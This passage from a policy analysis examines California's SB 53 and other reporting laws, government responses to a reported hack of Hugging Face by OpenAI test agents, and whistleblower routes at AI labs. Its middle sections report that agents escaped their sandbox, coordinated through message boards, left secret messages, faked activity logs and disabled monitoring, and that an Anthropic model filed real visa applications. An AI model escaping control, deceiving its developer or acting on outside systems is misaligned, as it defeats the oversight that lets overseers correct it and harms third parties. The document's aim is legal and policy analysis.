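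The exception for tests is also open to dispute. KQED reads it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena say it arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. The wording supports their view, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

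They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than the mass harm that SB 53 describes. But the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

Cal OES, which receives the reports, took a firmer position. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a California Assembly committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs fairly clearly deceives a developer, so the case that reporting was mandatory is stronger now than when Snow spoke. Cal OES has not announced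 a change in its position.

The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, which any business can suffer, but less convincing for an attack by a company's own models, because loss of control is one of the dangers that led California to pass the law. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

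Arnold and Llerena also object that a company has to know whether a model deceived it, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether the law requires a report. But officials need reports to find out those things. The laws in New York and Illinois define the incidents identically, so they have the same problem.

Even a mandatory report would have given California little information, since SB 53 requires hardly more than a date and a short summary. To judge the hack, officials would have needed to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting agencies set reporting rules and investigate, so that they can demand such details.

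Nobody outside the state government can easily check how the law is working, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. That same day, a news release from the Governor of California (2026) listed SB 53's incident reporting among the state's achievements.

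### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Publicity brought in officials who have no role under SB 53. The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step | Rung | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter demanding answers | 1. Letter of inquiry | 13 |
| 10 August | California Assembly committee | Hearing on the hack | 2. Hearing | 20 |
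| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena | 4. Subpoena | 34 |
| 1–6 September | California's attorney general | Formal investigation announced | 3. Formal investigation | 42–47 |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom | Order to state agencies to prepare stronger rules | None yet; could lead to 6. New law | 59 |
| 30 September | California's attorney general | Subpoena | 4. Subpoena | 71 |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Lawsuit | 5. Lawsuit or penalty | 118 |

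Iowa led the first letter, which *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) describes as a response to OpenAI's lack of oversight. The states also told Sam Altman to preserve all materials about the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall joined that letter and issued his subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

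Iowa and Alabama are not among the three states whose AI reporting laws Arnold and Llerena discuss. A confidential report to Cal OES would have gone to California officials and perhaps the federal government, but SB 53 does not provide for sending it to other states. Alabama could act early because the facts were public, the advantage that theory predicts for public disclosure.

California's formal investigation of OpenAI became public in the first six days of September, but informal contact with the company probably began in July. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), dated 1 October, says Rob Bonta announced the formal investigation "last month", and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) had reported it by 6 September. Shopifreaks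 also relays Bonta's statement to Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, says only that he began investigating after the attack.

Bonta may have had a private source of information that few attorneys general have. The agreement that settled OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 requires the company's senior executives to be available to meet his office every quarter. Nobody has shown that he learned anything about the hack this way.

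Federal action has been less visible. Mission Local reported that, by early September, members of Congress had demanded important records from OpenAI and received little. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions press reports from the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers.

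Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

The fullest public account of the hack came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI gave both groups access, and they published their report in late August. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board agents were using to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

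OpenAI restricted the researchers' investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

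A government deciding whether to act needs answers to these questions. The report established what the agents had done, but a company's legal position depends heavily on whether it knew of earlier escapes and kept testing or had no warning. Only an authority with the power to demand documents, or an insider willing to provide them, could pursue the matter without OpenAI's permission.

### The grounds for California's lawsuit

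Bonta's complaint covers what the researchers left out. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and did not follow its own internal policies.

The two laws named at the head of the complaint are the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Under that law, Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

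California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The most important request is for a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. SB 53 only lets Bonta seek fines. An order against unsafe testing would not necessarily stop a training run, but it would be a stronger state action than any other that has followed a disclosure about a lab. The court has not yet ruled.

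OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Some of that openness did help the state. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A wider reporting duty for all labs would reduce that disadvantage.

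Bonta's investigation also revealed incidents that OpenAI had not made public. According to Xinhua, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

Even so, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. It answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Attorney General's office knew roughly how many incidents there had been, but not what had happened in many of them.

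### Whether staff helped the state

The complaint's introduction quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" as warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This prediction about AI development helps explain why the case matters, but it is not evidence of what happened in July.

The introduction relies on other sources for its main facts. It attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI, and the identification of the later attacks to OpenAI and third parties. The complaint's figure of 700 agents matches METR's count, which suggests that the state used the published investigation. When Bonta announced the September subpoena, he described it as part of his investigation into the incidents and did not credit an employee.

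There is no public evidence that the subpoena or lawsuit depended on a staff report, but a confidential source is still possible. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it believes but has not yet proved. Its claims about OpenAI's internal culture and policies are the kind an insider could support. If an employee did help, Bonta would have good reason not to say so.

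### The campaign for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it.

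OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would meet this definition. An agent that escaped a test but never reached an outside system might not, even though such an escape could give officials an earlier warning.

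The proposal would also impose costs on OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, acknowledged that the protections might be necessary but said smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. Limiting the duty to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with some of its rules, would address much of this objection.

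OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the reporting rules did not change. On 18 September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to recommend improvements and to speed up work on two new laws about independent AI verifiers and auditors.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says his recent actions came amid revelations about agents defeating AI companies' security protocols, as well as apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI. When the state published its recommendations in November, he again cited dozens of recent escapes from testing. This is strong evidence that publicity about the incidents influenced him, though the bioweapon attempts and the wider debate about AI may have too.

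New legislation could follow fairly soon. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that Newsom was planning another order to help agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. Four lawmakers had reportedly drafted bills based on the recommendations. A special legislative session would let new laws take effect immediately, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to call it. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" and state power to shut down dangerous systems.

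### The Midas Project's complaint about SB 53

An earlier dispute shows that legal power alone doesn't guarantee a quick response. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group said OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards against misalignment (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions), and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

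SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so Bonta could have sued if the group was right. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation and has announced no case over the allegation in the ten months since.

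In principle, SB 53 fit this case better than it fit the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General clearly had the power to enforce the framework, and anyone could compare the framework with OpenAI's published account of the model. Yet the hack, which Cal OES considered outside the reporting rules, led to a lawsuit in under four months.

The difference may partly be legal, since the framework is ambiguous and a judge might accept OpenAI's reading of it. But the hack also had a victim and drew worldwide publicity, and the company admitted the central facts. The February complaint was about a missing precaution, and nobody could point to any damage.

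A confidential report from an employee could have helped a great deal in this case. The Midas Project had to rely on public documents, but someone who had seen the model's test results, or internal discussions of what the framework meant, could have told Bonta's office whether OpenAI's explanation was sound. Because the allegation was that OpenAI had violated state law, any of its employees in California could report it with legal protection.

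### Anthropic's report about visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through a real State Department website. This disclosure got a much faster response, as the White House's AI task force demanded incident reports from all AI companies on the day Anthropic contacted it.

The government's same-day response was faster than any that followed the Hugging Face hack, but much weaker, because the demand had no stated legal basis or penalty. The government acted quickly once it knew, but by then more than four months had passed since the first application in May.

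Officials may have acted quickly because the applications had gone to the government's own website, so the incident affected them directly. It may also have helped that they had spent the summer reading about escaped agents. A private report about the same model behaviour a year earlier might have received only an acknowledgement.

SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the applications. They injured nobody, and the law's deception category covers models that deceive their developer rather than a government department. OpenAI's proposed amendment might not have covered them either, because filling in a form on a public website doesn't necessarily bypass security or expose confidential information. A rule that lists specific harms can easily miss an unexpected incident. This supports Arnold and Llerena's proposal to require reports of anything that would change officials'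 understanding of the risks.

The episode is evidence that a company's own report can get the federal government's attention without a reporting law. It is weak evidence about reports by staff, because Anthropic chose to report and did not have to fear dismissal.

### Where the disclosures came from

The main disclosures about OpenAI's agents came from several kinds of source.

| Date in 2026 | What became known | Who disclosed it |
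|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The breach at Hugging Face | The victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | The company |
| Early August | The agents had coordinated through message boards | OpenAI staff at a security conference |
| Late August | The agents had faked activity logs | Outside investigators, with OpenAI's permission |
| September | Agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reporters |
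| 30 September | OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 third parties | The company |
| November | OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control | California's attorney general, from what OpenAI told his office |

The conference talk is the only entry that names staff, and they appear to have spoken for OpenAI. Employees may have helped in less visible ways. Reuters could have had sources inside OpenAI, and one of the three safety researchers the company later fired had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. Arnold and Llerena note that employees at OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked many of the questions that helped outsiders understand the hack.

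Still, the incidents mostly compare publicity with a reporting law, and the result probably overstates what an employee could achieve by going public. Hugging Face had evidence on its own servers and no employer to punish it, and OpenAI confirmed its account within five days. If an employee had announced the agents' escape before anyone outside OpenAI noticed it, the company might have denied it, and she might have had no safe way to prove her claim.

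But an OpenAI employee could have warned officials earlier, before Hugging Face had an attack to report. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack. If someone there understood what it meant, a report to the state then might have led officials to ask questions while there was still time to improve the sandbox.

SB 53's narrow definition would have made that report harder. If OpenAI had no duty to report the May activity, an employee could not have cited its silence as a violation. A covered employee could instead have warned of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but she would have had to connect odd behaviour in a test to possible mass harm.

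She might have had a better case under California's older labour law if she believed OpenAI was misleading customers about how securely it tested its models, because Bonta now argues in court that such statements violate the Unfair Competition Law. If the court agrees, staff at other labs will have a much clearer reason to take similar evidence to his office before an attack.

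## Which route staff are willing to use

Anyone at OpenAI who recognised the danger before the Hugging Face attack would still have needed to know of an outside channel, trust it and accept the risk of using it. There is very little good evidence on how many lab employees would use such a channel. No published survey appears to have asked a known sample of frontier lab staff whether they would report a danger to a public authority.

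### What surveys and interviews have found

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm. Of those surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

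This is weak evidence about the leading labs. "AI workers" could include people at any company that builds AI products. The question also covered "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82%. People who have felt silenced may also be more willing to answer the survey. An employee who won't challenge her manager in front of colleagues might still write privately to the Attorney General.

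A better survey is under way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which disclosure channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

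The survey's design shows why good data is scarce. AIWI has to check that respondents work at a lab without finding out who they are, so it recruits through verified entry points, asks trivia that only insiders would know and removes inconsistent answers. It promises to collect no metadata, but on the same page it describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. Nervous employees might notice this and decide not to take part. If the most frightened staff don't respond, the results will understate how afraid lab staff are.

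AIWI has also interviewed current and former lab staff. Its 2025 campaign post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, concludes that many don't know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The post gives no figure for "many", and AIWI was using the interviews to support a campaign. Still, the second insider's worry points to a serious problem for lawmakers, because a retaliation law is much easier to apply to a dismissal than to a dull assignment or a missed promotion.

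Past disclosures are a useful check on what staff say. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involved named people at AI and other technology companies, and in the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six of the anonymous cases were from OpenAI and five were from xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces named disclosure.

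That conclusion is plausible, but it compares two kinds of public disclosure. AIWI worked from public sources, so its collection could not include an employee who told a regulator in confidence and stayed hidden. The cases suggest that insiders want anonymity and that many will go through a journalist to get it.

The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, agrees that many of them choose anonymity because they fear retaliation. In a statement that AIWI published, it advises whistleblowers to get a lawyer as early as possible. Its view is based on its experience with whistleblowers rather than a survey.

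### The companies' own reporting policies

Most people try to raise a concern inside the company first. AIWI's campaign post cites SEC data showing that three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had done so. A company's policy may therefore be where an employee first learns that she can report to the government.

OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the row over its non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy as vague about protection and noted that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company in any resulting dispute. Anthropic was then about to publish its own policy. OpenAI updated its policy in 2026 after similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered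 when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) sets out companies' answers to a questionnaire. Several companies said their reporting channels include direct disclosure to "a statutory or supervisory authority", but an engineer who reads such a policy still has to work out which authority to contact. A policy that named the California Attorney General and gave the hotline number would be much more useful. The questionnaire also asked whether former employees and contractors had fewer channels or weaker protection than current staff, which matters because so many of the known AI whistleblowers had already left their companies.

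Independent reviewers have mostly not measured whether staff are willing to use each route. AIWI scores how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, and it warns that a published policy can still be ineffective. Its founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often staff use their internal channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not committed to publishing this information by December 2025.

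Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies rather than their whistleblowing policies. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, so an employee there who is worried about her managers may have nobody independent of them to approach.

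The same study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording also weakens confidential reporting, because an employee will struggle to show the Attorney General that a company broke a promise to consider something.

Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

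### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and each posted their own version of events on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) compares their versions with the company's.

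Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company brought in to examine the attack. He said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

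Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

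Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), adds that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three authors advocate for AI whistleblowers, and this is Wang's side of the story, not an independent finding.

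OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found the three violated clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), an AFP story, reports the company's claim that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

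The main facts are still in dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled or who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers deny any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also deny leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The Information published an article on the subject on 1 September.

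Both sides could be partly right. Korbak might have told METR something that a company rule forbade while believing his job required it. OpenAI might also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. The company could settle part of the argument by naming the rule each of them broke, though it may have legal or security reasons not to.

In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders had difficulty telling whether the firing was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that because almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, it warns everyone still at the company that they could be fired for objecting.

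That argument also applies to the October dismissals. An OpenAI researcher who is thinking of speaking to an outsider knows that Korbak, the company's own contact for an evaluator, lost his job and says it was because of that contact. She doesn't know whether he broke a rule. The three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the colleagues, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made anyone more willing to speak.

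### Why contact with an evaluator has no clear protection

METR is a private organisation, so an employee who gives it information has not reported to a public authority. She has not made a public disclosure either, because the public can't read what she told METR. METR might later publish the information or pass it to officials, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access must respect the terms of that access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only six days inside the company after the Hugging Face attack.

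Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that he was not aware of any whistleblower law that covers contact with private groups like METR. Neither California's laws nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers it.

The three might still have a legal case if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for something they said internally. Balesni said he had worked with senior executives and the board, but general advice on safety is not necessarily a protected disclosure under California law.

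Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. An AI lab has real secrets, and a private group has no public duty to keep them or to act on them. A law that let any employee disclose them to any nonprofit would be hard to defend.

A narrow rule could protect staff who truthfully answer questions from an evaluator the company itself has invited, within an agreed scope, much as employees can answer a financial auditor. The evaluator can't do the job if staff are afraid to answer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord two days before the dismissals, and one of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and those contracts could specify what staff may tell them.

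The dismissals got a government response even though the contact with METR had not been a report to the government. Within days, Congressman Greg Casar of Texas called the dismissals "outrageous" and promised to demand answers. The House Democrats' letter of 29 October followed and remains the strongest known official response to the dismissals themselves, though it is on the lowest rung of the ladder of state action. California's subpoena and a reported Federal Trade Commission investigation came in the same week as the dismissals, but both concerned the safety of OpenAI's models and how the company tested them.

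### What each route costs the person who takes it

AI staff differ from whistleblowers in other industries mainly in the equity they risk losing. Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. OpenAI has since dropped the exit terms that put those shares at risk, but the San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) points out that SB 53 does not address companies taking equity back.

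Every route puts an employee's unvested shares at risk, because she normally loses them when she leaves. Suppose a researcher expects $3 million in shares to vest over the next three years. If she reports confidentially and there is a 10% chance that the company identifies and fires her, her expected loss is $300,000. If she speaks publicly under her own name and the chance of dismissal is 70%, it is $2.1 million. Resigning in protest costs her the full $3 million. These probabilities are invented, but the ranking of the three routes is probably right for most staff.

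Courts can compensate whistleblowers for some of what they lose, but not reliably. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI described his case. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team, said she had been terrified of never getting another job in technology. By contrast, the San Francisco Public Press found that the better-known AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed "A Right to Warn" had continued their careers.

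Legal risk depends on what people reveal as well as whom they tell. Former employees who post only their opinions on X, as Mrinank Sharma did, risk little unless they have signed a non-disparagement clause. Those who publish test results could face a claim for breach of contract. Such claims can last for years. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. At a public event in London in late 2025, she stayed silent and pointed to her fellow speaker whenever Facebook came up.

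Anonymity is also less secure than it was. AIWI's case collection describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to find leakers. The team used it to compare news articles with internal Slack messages, emails and documents and see which employees had access to the leaked information. A confidential report is safer from this method because there is no article to compare, although an investigator's questions can still reveal the source.

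The table compares the costs for an employee in California.

| Route | Job | Equity | Legal exposure | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to an authority | The law forbids retaliation if it covers her report, but she may have to sue | She loses unvested shares if the company fires her | Low if the law covers her report | Officials may know her name, but the public usually doesn't |
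| Anonymous leak to the press | At risk only if the company identifies her | The same | High if she shares confidential documents | Depends on how many people had access to the information |
| Public statement under her own name | High risk if she stays; gone if she resigns | Resigning costs her all unvested shares | Low for opinions, high for confidential facts | None |
| Mixed route | The law may protect her report but not her public statement | Depends on whether the company identifies her or she resigns | Depends on what she publishes | Lasts only if both officials and journalists protect it |
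| Contact with an outside evaluator | Depends on what the company allows | She loses unvested shares if the company fires her | High if she goes beyond what the company authorised | Low, since the company often arranges the contact |

### Whether confidential channels keep attracting reports

Staff have more to lose by going public, which supports the main argument for confidential channels, that they draw more reports and draw them earlier. An employee can file a confidential report while she still has her job and before she is sure enough to stake her career on it. A public resignation usually comes at the end of a longer process. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press only as a last resort. He sees only the people who reach that last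 stage, but they could have given an authority the same information much sooner.

The anonymous signatures on "A Right to Warn" suggest that staff prefer to avoid exposure, but this doesn't mean they prefer to report to regulators. The 16 anonymous insiders in AIWI's collection went to journalists, who can offer confidentiality and also publish within weeks. Regulators can offer confidentiality too, but a person who reports to them may never find out whether anyone read the report.

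One argument against confidential channels is that staff will stop using a channel that produces no visible result. AIWI's interviews offer some support for this, since staff suspected that internal reports would achieve nothing. If 20 employees use a new hotline in its first year and the number halves each year because staff see no results, only five will use it in the third year. By then, a public route that attracts five people every year would bring in as many warnings.

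The SEC's experience suggests that a low success rate alone doesn't deter people from reporting. Tips rose sharply in 2025 even though very few earn an award. But the SEC pays large rewards and announces its cases, so people who have heard nothing about their own tip can still see that the system sometimes works. An AI hotline with no rewards and no published cases would give staff much less reason to keep reporting.

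Confidential channels probably bring in more reports at first, and sooner. Whether that continues depends largely on what staff hear back. LawAI told California's expert advisers in 2025 that handling reports well was perhaps even more important than protecting the people who make them. An authority could confidentially tell each employee who made a report whether it had opened an inquiry, and include outcomes in any yearly totals it publishes. Because it would oversee only a few labs, it would have to keep those totals broad enough that no company could recognise its own case and start looking for the source.
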